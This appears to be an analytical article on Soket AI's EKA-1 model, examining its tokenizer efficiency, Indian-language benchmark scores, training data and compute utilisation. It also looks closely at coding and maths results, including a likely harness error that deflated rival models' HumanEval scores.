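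$$P(x_1, \dots, x_M) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i)$$

Suppose the vocabulary contains बाजार ("market") with a probability of 0.0001 and the ending ात with 0.002. Cutting बाजारात into these two pieces has a probability of 0.0000002. Cutting it into बा, जा and रात (Hindi for "night"), with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0005, has a probability of 0.0000000005, so the tokenizer chooses the first cut. Each extra piece multiplies the total by another small number, so cuts with fewer pieces are generally favoured. A seven-character word can be cut in 64 ways, but the tokenizer avoids trying them all by using the Viterbi algorithm, which works from left to right and keeps only the most probable way to cut the text up to each point.

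The efficiency of EKA-1's tokenizer probably comes more from the size of its vocabulary and the mix of its training text than from its unigram design. Kudo compared unigram with BPE in machine translation and found almost the same quality when each method split every sentence in only one way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Gnani.ai, another of the Mission's twelve developers. Expanding that model's vocabulary from 131,072 to 163,072 entries cut its average fertility in Indian languages by 38.6 per cent.

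### Soket's measurements

Soket AI trained more than 200 tokenizers and chose among them by fertility on text they had not been trained on. This text covered Indian languages, English, other regional languages, code and mathematics. On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, the chosen tokenizer uses 5 per cent fewer tokens than Sarvam-105B and 69 per cent fewer than Qwen3. Text that takes 1,000 tokens in EKA-1 therefore takes about 1,050 in Sarvam-105B and 3,200 in Qwen3. A document that fills EKA-1's 64K window would take about 211,000 tokens in Qwen3.

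The same vocabulary also produced the fewest tokens on mathematics of any open tokenizer Soket tested. It was within about 3 per cent of the best on English and within 5 per cent on code.

Soket's comparison with Qwen3 looks sound. Its two percentages imply that Qwen3 needs about 3.1 times as many tokens as Sarvam-105B. Arimbur and colleagues found that the older Qwen2.5 needs 3.4 times as many as Sarvam for both Hindi and Marathi, so Soket's figure is, if anything, modest. Soket measured its 5 per cent lead over Sarvam on its own test text, and the lead is small enough that different text could change it. The lead is easy to check because the tokenizer is public and counting tokens doesn't need a GPU.

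Other tokenizers already do better on Indian languages. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), the same three researchers allow common phrases such as "of the" to become single tokens. Their tokenizer has 262,144 entries, the same number as Sarvam's, but needs 14 per cent fewer tokens at the median of 25 Indian languages. The researchers had not yet evaluated any model trained with it.

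They also show why a developer might accept less than the best efficiency. A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, so entries for one language leave fewer for the others. When they added training text for the languages in which their tokenizer was still less efficient than GPT-4o's, it overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages but fell behind in eight, and became less efficient in English and Indian languages. One version of their tokenizer needed 11 to 29 per cent more tokens than GPT-4o's for programming languages. Soket wanted a model for code and mathematics as well as Indian languages, so it was reasonable to aim for a tokenizer that was close to the best on all of them.

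A larger vocabulary would ease the competition for entries, but the model has to store a vector for each entry. If EKA-1's vectors are as long as Nemotron 3 Nano's, a table for 256K entries holds about 0.7 billion numbers, equal to about a fifth of EKA-1's active parameters. The model uses all of these numbers at every step to score the possible next tokens.

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, often mixed with English, and a tokenizer that is efficient in native scripts may not be efficient on this text. The tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an earlier and smaller Sarvam model, is the most efficient of the nine on Marathi in its native script but the least efficient on Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English). It uses 2.24 tokens per word on Hinglish, against 1.53 for Sarvam-30B. Soket's selection test has no separate category for this kind of text, although a bank's chatbot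 would receive a lot of it.

### Scores on MILU and XQuAD-IN

Lower fertility means a model needs less computation to run. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025), which describes another tokenizer for Indian languages, links it to a 44 per cent gain in throughput. But earlier research that Arimbur and colleagues cite found that fewer tokens do not by themselves produce a better model. Soket tested EKA-1 on two benchmarks of Indian-language ability.

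*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge with about 79,600 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Indian public examinations, in ten Indian languages and English. The questions cover 41 subjects, and many are specifically Indian, such as what kind of waves the FASTag system at toll gates uses. To fill gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o translate about a quarter of the questions from English. Translations make up 83 per cent of the Punjabi questions but under 1 per cent of the Hindi ones. For open models, the researchers count the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice.

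XQuAD-IN tests reading comprehension. To create it for *IndicGenBench*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had professionals translate 240 English Wikipedia passages and 1,190 questions about them into 12 Indian languages. The answer is always in the passage. For example, one Punjabi passage describes Operation Glory, the exchange of war dead after the Korean War, and the question is about its purpose.

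| Model | MILU (%) | XQuAD-IN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.4 | 80.2 |
| **EKA-1** | **49.9** | **86.0** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.3 | 86.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.5 | 84.6 |
| Sarvam-30B | 48.3 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 45.0 | 64.2 |

EKA-1 is fourth of eight on both, according to Soket AI, which ran the comparison. Fourth place on MILU is less impressive than it sounds, because the leaders are more than 19 points ahead. Four models, including EKA-1, are within 1.6 points of one another, and rewording the prompts could plausibly change their order. Guessing among four options gets about 25 per cent, so EKA-1's 49.9 is roughly the score of a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. Muse-Glimmer's score corresponds to knowing nearly two-thirds. GPT-4o averaged 74.7 per cent in 2024 in tests by Verma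 and colleagues, but the methods differed, so the comparison is rough.

The XQuAD-IN result is better, but its level depends on an AI judge, another language model that decides whether each answer is right. Singh and colleagues originally graded by word overlap with a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is one word and the model gives a correct nine-word sentence containing it, *P* is 1/9, *R* is 1 and the score is only 0.2. A judge can give the same sentence full marks, which is fairer to models that give longer answers, but the result then depends on how well the judge handles 12 languages and how strict it is. EKA-1's 86.0 therefore can't be compared with the 69.3 for Google's PaLM-2-L, the best model in the original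 tests, because that score was based on word overlap. The ranking of the eight models is more reliable than the scores themselves, provided that the judge treats all the models' answers alike.

The table shows little evidence that a more efficient tokenizer leads to better answers. Sarvam-30B has the same tokenizer as Sarvam-105B, so its efficiency is within about 5 per cent of EKA-1's, but it scores 23 points lower on XQuAD-IN. GPT-OSS-20B is within a point of EKA-1 on both benchmarks, although OpenAI's tokenizer probably needs about a quarter more tokens for Hindi. The models also differ in size, data and post-training, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the tokenizer.

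Training data is a more likely reason for the gap to the leaders, at least on MILU, which tests what a model already knows. Developers with more money can also generate Indian-language text in large quantities. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pool of about 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 Indian languages, which NVIDIA built partly by translating English documents with Google's Gemma. EKA-1 was pretrained on 6.5 trillion tokens in total, including all languages and code.

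Most of the other models have also had reinforcement learning, which EKA-1 has not, but it doesn't necessarily improve performance in Indian languages. Raj and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model better at mathematics and science but worse at finding answers in Indian-language passages. Their rewards had not required the model to answer in the language of the question, and adding a reward for doing so solved the problem. Something similar may have lowered the XQuAD-IN scores of Sarvam-30B and Nemotron 3 Nano, which are surprisingly poor for a task in which the passage contains the answer. Soket could have the same problem when it finishes EKA-1's reinforcement learning.

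Neither benchmark involves writing more than a short answer. In 2024, Singh and colleagues found that models were better at understanding languages with little online text than at writing in them. PaLM-2-L scored 56.9 when translating into the Indian languages with the most online text, but 41.9 for those with the least. When it translated from these languages into English, its score fell only from 68.2 to 62.6. EKA-1's score of 86.0 is good evidence that it can read a passage in a major Indian language, but weaker evidence that it can draft a letter in one.

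### How many languages EKA-1 covers

The official statement, as IANS reported it, says EKA-1 has "advanced capabilities" in English and all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution.

That is compatible with Soket's own totals of 39 natural and 100 programming languages in the training corpus, and with the "over 100" in the press release Evertiq quoted, which counts both kinds. If the 39 include all 22 scheduled languages and English, 16 others remain. A language's presence in the corpus doesn't mean the model is good at it. AIKosh's *EKA_PretrainingIndicCorpus_v1* (2025), the page for a dataset from the same project, is even less specific and lists "All Indic languages including English". India has more than 120 languages, so "all" presumably means the scheduled ones.

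The test results cover far fewer. MILU has Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu, and XQuAD-IN has the same ten plus Assamese and Urdu. That leaves ten scheduled languages in which EKA-1 has no result on either benchmark:

- Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani and Maithili
- Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali and Sindhi

The government's claim about these ten languages may be true, but the two benchmarks can't support it. *IndicGenBench* has suitable translation tests for seven of the ten. The model cards for Sarvam's 30B and 105B models report performance across 22 Indian languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model.

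Even for the 12 languages with results, Soket's headline comparison gives only one average per benchmark, which can hide wide differences between languages. GPT-4o-mini averaged 57.2 per cent on MILU in 2024, but scored 63.1 in Hindi and 47.3 in Odia. The standard MILU average also includes English, where GPT-4o-mini scored 70.5. If Soket averaged in the same way, EKA-1's score in Indian languages alone is probably somewhat below its reported average of 49.9.

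## Training data, training stages and computing power

Soket trained EKA-1 in three phases: pretraining on short stretches of text, mid-training on longer ones, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The final run used 896 GPUs for about five weeks, which is a long time for the number of tokens involved.

### The corpus and its filters

Soket AI collected 13 trillion tokens from web crawls, code, mathematics, scientific text, books and synthetic data (text that software has written or translated). It pretrained the model on 6.5 trillion tokens from this corpus. It probably sampled the sources unevenly, since developers usually draw heavily on their best sources, sometimes repeating them several times, and take much less from the rest. Soket may have stopped at 6.5 trillion to save computing time, since another 6.5 trillion tokens would have roughly doubled the GPU-hours.

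All of the text went through filters with separate thresholds for each language. A typical filter scores each page, for example with a language-identification program's confidence score, and drops pages below a threshold. These scores aren't comparable between languages. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share a script, which makes them harder to tell apart, so a good Nepali page often scores lower than a good Tamil one. If good Tamil pages score about 0.95 and good Nepali pages about 0.75, a single threshold of 0.8 would remove most of the good Nepali text, while 0.6 would let in a lot of bad Tamil. Separate thresholds solve this, but they are hard to set for a language with little good text to calibrate them on.

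At least some of Soket's data is public. Project EKA's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025) is a 458 GB collection that Soket and the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar published on AIKosh. It contains news, research and educational publications, government releases, open web text and specialised material on subjects such as agriculture and health. English text takes four or five bytes per token and Indian scripts take more, so the collection probably holds no more than about 100 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the 13 trillion. Project EKA describes it as training data for the planned 120-billion-parameter model. The AIKosh page links to EKA-1, so Soket probably used the collection for EKA-1 too, but this is unconfirmed. The dataset is open source according to its description, but the formal licence field forbids commercial use.

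EKA-1 was pretrained on fewer tokens than several mixture-of-experts models of about the same size. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Mini, a model from the American company Arcee that is almost the same size as EKA-1. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, another Mamba-attention hybrid, built by a publicly funded German consortium. The figure for Sarvam-30B comes from Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), and the one for Nemotron 3 Nano comes from NVIDIA's report.

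| Model | Total parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | 26.3 billion | 6.5 trillion |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 10 trillion |
| Sarvam-30B | 30 billion | 16 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 25 trillion |
| Soofi S | 30 billion | 27 trillion |

The comparison slightly understates EKA-1's training data, because its tokenizer fits more Indian-language text into each token than most others do. It has no such advantage for English and code, which probably make up most of the corpus.

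### Synthetic data and the claim of training from scratch

According to Business Standard and the model's AIKosh listing, Soket built EKA-1 from scratch. This usually means that the model's parameters started out random instead of coming from another company's finished model. Soket had a practical reason to work this way, based on its experience with an earlier model, Pragna-1B. Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine that adapting TinyLlama, a small English-centred model, had worked less well for Indian languages than he expected, so the team pretrained its own model.

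Synthetic data is a second way for one model's abilities to get into another. If a developer has Alibaba's Qwen write a million worked solutions to maths problems and trains a new model on them, the new model has partly learned its mathematics from Qwen, even though no parameters were copied. In the introduction to its report, Soket lists synthetic data as one of several sources, without giving its share or naming the models that generated it. So "from scratch" fairly describes EKA-1's parameters, but it does not establish that the training text contained no output from foreign models.

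Developers of Indian-language models have good reason to use synthetic text because natural text is scarce. According to Kunchukuttan's *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*, the Sangraha project machine-translated the whole English Wikipedia into 14 languages, producing 90 billion tokens. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a larger effort that produced 540 billion tokens, about a twelfth of the number used to pretrain EKA-1. Its filters check, among other things, whether the text is in the right language, fluent and free of certain biases. Soket AI Labs also has experience with translated data. One of its earlier datasets contains about 200,000 Wikipedia articles on Indian subjects in English and six Indian languages, totaling some 1.56 billion tokens.

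Some synthetic text comes from Indian models, such as IndicTrans2, which was used to translate text for Sangraha. But the text an Indian model translates may itself have been generated by a foreign one. BhashaKritika includes Indian-language translations of Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style documents that Hugging Face generated with a model from the French company Mistral. A model trained on those translations would learn partly from Mistral's model.

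For a bank or ministry, this kind of dependence is much milder than renting a foreign model, because nobody can withdraw text that Soket already has. The risks are that the original model's mistakes and biases carry over, and that some AI companies' terms forbid using their output to train competing models. Sarvam has made a stronger claim than Soket. Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said everything it has built is "from scratch, with no data dependency", according to Business Today.

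Soket may come to rely less on other companies' models. Business Standard reports that Soket is already using EKA-1 to train a much larger model, which could mean that EKA-1 writes some of the training text.

### From 4K to 64K tokens

In pretraining, Soket AI gave the model texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Two mid-training stages then raised this limit to about 64,000 tokens and increased the share of long documents, whole code repositories and text that involves a lot of reasoning.

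Starting with short texts takes less computing power, because attention requires more work per token in a longer text. If EKA-1's six attention layers each have 32 heads with vectors of 128 numbers, comparing tokens adds about 3 per cent to the model's arithmetic at 4K tokens and about 45 per cent at 64K. Most web pages are also too short to teach the model much about long contexts.

A model trained only on short texts needs some adjustment before it can handle long ones, because its attention layers use rotary embeddings, which rotate different pairs of numbers in each query and key at different speeds. A slow pair that takes 20,000 tokens to make a full turn, for example, rotates by at most 74 degrees across a 4,096-token text. Across 65,536 tokens it makes more than three full turns, which produces angles that did not occur in pretraining and makes the attention scores unreliable.

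Slowing the rotation fixes this. At a sixteenth of its old speed, the same pair turns 74 degrees over the full 65,536 tokens, which is within the range covered in earlier training. YaRN, the method Soket used during fine-tuning, slows the slowly rotating pairs and leaves the fastest unchanged. The fast pairs have already turned through every angle many times, and the model needs them to tell neighbouring words apart.

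EKA-1's other 46 layers have no position settings to change. A Mamba-2 layer, for example, applies the same update rule at token 50,000 as at token 50. This is why Soket says that extending the context requires adapting only the rotary embeddings of six layers. The other layers still need training on long documents, because texts of 4K tokens never require a Mamba-2 layer to preserve a detail for 60,000 tokens.

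Supervised fine-tuning went through three context lengths: 4K, 16K and 64K. Soket reports that the loss, which measures prediction error, fell smoothly throughout. This is good evidence that the longer texts did not destabilise training, but weaker evidence that EKA-1 can find a single clause in a 64K document. Establishing that requires a retrieval test such as RULER.

### What the optimizers do

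At each training step, the software calculates a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into changes to the parameters. Soket used the Muon optimizer for parameters that form matrices and AdamW for the rest.

AdamW treats each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient, $m$, and another of the gradient squared, $v$. Leaving out some small corrections, the update for a parameter $\theta$ is:

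$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda\theta \right)$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ puts all parameters on the same scale, so a parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 10. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays close to zero and the parameter barely moves. The last term, with a small constant $\lambda$, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero to keep it from growing unnecessarily.

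Muon works on a whole matrix at once. The averaged gradient of a matrix is a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength, and usually a few strong patterns drown out the others. Muon keeps the patterns but makes them all equally strong. In mathematical terms, it splits the averaged gradient $M$ into two matrices of directions, $U$ and $V$, and a list of strengths, $\Sigma$, and then drops the strengths:

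$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad U V^{\top}$$

Muon gives the patterns in each weight update equal strength, so patterns with strengths of 100, 5 and 1 would all end up at 1. The model can then learn from rare patterns in the data at the same pace as from common ones. Separating the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

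Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half the computation of AdamW to reach the same loss. Muon also uses less memory because it stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two. At four bytes per number, the averages for 26.3 billion parameters would take up about 210 GB with AdamW and 105 GB with Muon. AdamW remains the usual choice for parameters that aren't matrices, and often for the table of token vectors.

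### How QK-Clip limits attention scores

Muon is known to make attention scores grow very large. In one of Moonshot's test runs, they climbed above 1,000. Because the attention formula takes the exponential of the scores, scores that large can make an attention head put nearly all its weight on one token. With scaled scores of 400 and 390, for example, the first token gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. Small changes to the parameters can then switch the head's attention from one token to another, and the loss may jump or training may fail.

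Moonshot's solution was QK-Clip, named after the queries (Q) and keys (K). After each training step, the software looks up the largest score $S_{\max}$ that each attention head produced. If it is above a threshold $\tau$, the software shrinks the matrices that make that head's queries and keys:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}, \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\, W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\, W_K$$

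Moonshot set the threshold at 100. If a head's largest score is 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the software halves both matrices. A score is a query multiplied by a key, so it falls to a quarter, back to 100. The software leaves heads below the threshold unchanged. In latent attention, all of a layer's heads share the part of the key that carries position, so shrinking it for one head would affect the others. Moonshot therefore applied the whole correction for that part to the query.

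Soket AI combined QK-Clip with QK-LayerNorm, which rescales queries and keys before the layer compares them. Muon can also be stable without QK-Clip. Arcee trained Trinity Mini with Muon and reported no sudden jumps in the loss.

### Two totals for the training tokens

When MeitY announced EKA-1 in November, the news agency ANI reported, in a story carried by Webindia123, that the model was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Soket's report gives 6.5 trillion for pretraining. Mid-training could plausibly explain the difference, since a developer might include it in one total and leave it out of the other, but no source confirms this. ANI may also have made a mistake, as it apparently did with the number of languages.

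### How hard the GPUs worked

The final training run took about 794,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 896 Nvidia H100s, which works out to 886 hours, or 37 days, if all the GPUs ran without a break. Soket's earlier model, Pragna-1B, took about 8,000 GPU-hours on older A100s to train on 150 billion tokens. EKA-1 therefore used roughly a hundred times as many GPU-hours for 43 times as many tokens.

A standard rule of thumb estimates how much arithmetic the training involved. Each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and twice as many operations to calculate the gradients. For EKA-1's pretraining that comes to:

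$$6 \times (3.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

Over 794,000 GPU-hours, or 2.86 billion GPU-seconds, this is about 49 trillion operations per second for each GPU. Nvidia rates the standard server version of the H100 at 989 trillion per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so EKA-1's training used about 5 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity.

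No training run gets close to 100 per cent utilisation, but other mixture-of-experts models have done much better. OLMoE, a smaller model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion. The institute trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens in about ten days on 256 H100s, which gives 18 per cent by the same method. DeepSeek's published figures for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, give about 35 per cent, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has the same number of active parameters as EKA-1 and took a little over 210,000 H100-hours to train, about a quarter of EKA-1's total. OpenAI has not said exactly how many tokens it used, so the model's utilisation is unknown.

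The estimate for EKA-1 is probably somewhat low because it leaves out the attention comparisons, the multi-token prediction module, Muon's matrix multiplications and any calculations that the software repeated to save memory. If the 794,000 hours also cover mid-training and fine-tuning, it leaves out the tokens from those stages too. But EKA-1 would match OLMoE only if the total arithmetic were nearly four times the estimate, and using ANI's figure of 7.5 trillion tokens raises the result only to 5.7 per cent.

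More likely, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting. Mixture-of-experts models are prone to this because each expert gets few tokens at a time and tokens may have to move between GPUs. EKA-1 combines several recent components, and a company of 20 people may not have had time to write fast software for all of them. Hardware failures and restarts can also add to the total, since GPU-hours often include time when a cluster is idle.

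Soket says it designed EKA-1 to get the most quality out of each training operation. Low utilisation doesn't conflict with that goal, because an idle GPU performs no operations, but it does use up the GPU time that the IndiaAI Mission gave Soket. At OLMoE's utilisation of 18 per cent, the same 794,000 GPU-hours would have been enough to train on about 24 trillion tokens, nearly as many as NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano.

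## Test results in code, maths, knowledge and following instructions

Besides the two Indian-language benchmarks, Soket AI reports EKA-1's scores on nine tests, alongside those of the same seven open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, Sarvam-30B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. EKA-1 came first on two coding tests, last on a third, and last on following instructions. The two first places are doubtful because other researchers got far higher scores from two of the seven models on one of those tests.

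| Test | Task | EKA-1 (%) | Rank of 8 | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 80.5 | 5 | Qwen3.8-27B, 91.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 82.7 | 6 | Muse Glimmer, 88.3 |
| IFEval | Requests with rules that software can check | 72.6 | 8 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 94.5 |
| HumanEval | Completing a short Python function | 95.1 | 1 | GPT-OSS-20B, 90.9 |
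| HumanEval+ | The same problems, with stricter checks | 89.6 | 1 | GPT-OSS-20B, 86.0 |
| MBPP | Writing a short Python function from a brief description | 89.9 | 6 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 95.5 |
| MBPP+ | MBPP problems with stricter checks | 75.1 | 8 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 82.8 |
| GSM8K | School maths word problems | 92.0 | 7 | Muse Glimmer, 95.1 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths problems | 92.2 | 7 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 98.2 |

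EKA-1 is at a disadvantage for two reasons. It has had only supervised fine-tuning, while most of the other models have also had reinforcement learning. And while all eight models have between about 20 and 32 billion parameters, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B are dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, so they do seven or eight times as much arithmetic per token as EKA-1.

### Knowledge and reading

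MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question. EKA-1 gets about one question in five wrong, compared with one in twelve for Qwen3.8-27B. This is a respectable result given how much text Soket trained on. Nemotron 3 Nano is only 2.5 points ahead after pretraining on nearly four times as many tokens, and Sarvam-30B is more than ten points behind after pretraining on two and a half times as many.

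EKA-1's fifth place is less certain than its score. Soket reports 74.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Redux, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists the same model at 75.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. A model should do clearly better on the easier test, so Soket's setup probably lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score, perhaps because the model reasoned less before answering. With a fairer score, GPT-OSS-20B could well overtake EKA-1.

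BoolQ is a weak test for models this good. Answering "yes" every time gets about 62 per cent, and the eight models all score between 75.4 and 88.3. The ranking is also odd, since Gemma is second on MMLU-Redux but seventh here. Some of the questions have debatable answers, so a difference of a few points may reflect how a model treats borderline cases more than how well it reads.

### The coding scores

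Each HumanEval problem gives the model the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance. The model writes the rest, and the test software runs the result on sample inputs. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems with many more inputs, which catch mistakes such as mishandling an empty list. MBPP problems are about as hard, but the model gets a short request and writes the whole function.

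A model that does well on one of these tests should therefore do well on the other. In Soket's results, several do not:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EKA-1** | **95.1** | **89.6** | **89.9** | **75.1** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.9 | 86.0 | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.4 | 82.9 | 95.2 | 81.7 |
| Sarvam-30B | 84.8 | 78.0 | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 74.4 | 71.3 | 90.5 | 75.4 |
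| Muse Glimmer | 65.2 | 60.4 | 89.7 | 77.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.5 | 40.9 | 88.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34.8 | 33.5 | 95.5 | 82.8 |

Gemma scores highest of the eight models on MBPP and lowest on HumanEval. The scores are within 7 points of one another on MBPP but spread over 60 points on HumanEval.

Other researchers' results make it very unlikely that Gemma and GLM are this bad at HumanEval. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) studies how many experts a model can lose before its code gets worse, and includes scores for the complete models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 92.7 per cent on HumanEval+, 59 points more than in Soket's test, even with its reasoning switched off and its weights compressed to 8 bits. In *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a similar study from the Chinese company Tencent, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 79.9 per cent, 39 points above Soket's figure.

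Differences between test setups are normally much smaller than this. Both studies also tested an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on HumanEval+. Jha got 89.0 per cent and Song and Zheng got 91.5, a difference of four problems.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page reports that the same Gemma model scored 77.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that are mostly much harder than HumanEval's. Google is reporting on its own model, but a model that solves three-quarters of those problems should not fail two-thirds of HumanEval.

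The most likely cause is the way Soket's test software extracted the code from the models' replies. A chat model tends to write an introductory sentence, repeat the whole function in a code block and then explain it, and a reasoning model may first produce pages of notes containing draft code. The software has to find the final program among the other text. HumanEval questions also contain the start of the function, and some test programs paste the reply onto the end of it. That works if the reply contains only the missing lines. If it starts with "Here is the solution", the combined text isn't valid Python, and the model gets no credit even if its code is correct. MBPP questions don't include the start of a function, which would explain why the same models do well there.

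The small differences between HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores also fit this explanation. Gemma's percentages correspond to 57 problems solved under the basic checks and 55 under the strict ones, and GLM's to 68 and 67. Nearly every program that passed the basic checks also passed the strict ones, as you would expect if good programs were lost before the software could run them. If the models wrote weak code, the strict checks should have exposed mistakes in a good share of the programs that passed the basic ones.

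Another possible explanation is that some models reached the limit on reply length before they gave an answer. Meta's instructions for its model, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, warn that a reply cut off during reasoning contains no answer and produces no error message, so a test counts it as wrong. Users can't switch Muse Glimmer's reasoning off. This may have lowered its HumanEval score, but it got 96.6 per cent on MATH-500, where problems usually take more reasoning. A length limit would explain the HumanEval scores only if Soket set a much lower one for that test.

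This could all happen without bad faith. A developer knows its own model's reply format and will quickly notice if the test software mishandles it, but is less likely to check the failed answers of seven other models.

EKA-1's self-reported coding scores look believable. Its 89.6 on HumanEval+ and 75.1 on MBPP+ are close to Jha's results with reasoning off for Gemma (92.7 and 74.9) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (89.0 and 77.2). EKA-1 therefore seems about as good as other recent models of its size at writing short functions. The claim that it is the best of the eight does not hold up, because Jha's HumanEval+ score for Gemma is higher.

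Even EKA-1's lead over GPT-OSS-20B, whose HumanEval scores show no obvious fault, is only seven problems on HumanEval and six on HumanEval+. Jha puts the uncertainty on HumanEval+ at three to four points either way when comparing a model with a pruned copy of itself. The uncertainty is larger for unrelated models because they tend to fail on different problems, so a lead of about four points could be luck. EKA-1's last place on MBPP+ could also be luck, since its score corresponds to 284 of the 378 problems, one fewer than Nemotron 3 Nano.

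### Could the test problems have been in the training data?

HumanEval has been public since 2021, and its problems and solutions are widely copied online, so they can easily end up in training data. Developers check for this by searching the training text for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Jha searched a small collection of about 2,000 chat samples for 13-word runs and found matches for 9 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems and 2 of the 378 MBPP+ problems. The collection included a common set of coding exercises, so a developer can pick up HumanEval material unintentionally.

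Outsiders can't run this search on EKA-1 without the full corpus, but its scores show no obvious warning sign. Heavy exposure to HumanEval alone should make the HumanEval+ score unusually high compared with the MBPP+ score, and the gap between EKA-1's two scores is ordinary compared with those in Jha's results. This doesn't rule out exposure to both tests, and the rival models may have been exposed to them too. A better check would be to test EKA-1 on contest problems published after Soket finished collecting its data.

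### Maths

EKA-1 is seventh on both maths tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, ahead of only GLM-4.7-Flash. GSM8K has word problems that take a few steps of ordinary arithmetic, while MATH-500 has harder problems from school competitions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems and MATH-500 has 500, according to *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026).

EKA-1 makes many more errors than the leading models, a gap that the percentage scores understate. On MATH-500, it is 6 points behind Gemma but fails 39 problems where Gemma fails 9. On GSM8K, it fails about 106, compared with 65 for Muse Glimmer. The number of errors matters more than the number of correct answers to someone who wants to use the answers without checking each one.

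Still, 92.2 per cent on competition problems is a good score for a model without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can produce such a score if the examples contain enough worked solutions. Developers often use stronger models to write those solutions, and many of these models have had reinforcement learning. If Soket did the same, EKA-1 has already gained some of the benefit indirectly, and its own reinforcement learning may add less than the comparison suggests.

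### Following instructions, and the missing reinforcement learning

EKA-1's weakest result is on IFEval. The test's prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words, avoiding commas or answering in a particular data format. Soket reports the strict score, which counts a reply only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. EKA-1 missed at least one instruction in 27 per cent of the prompts, compared with under 6 per cent for Gemma. This matters because a bank's software may reject a reply in the wrong format even if the content is right.

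Soket's IFEval figures seem more reliable than its HumanEval figures. Soket reports 83.4 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash, and Song and Zheng report 79.7 per cent, which is close enough for tests run under different conditions.

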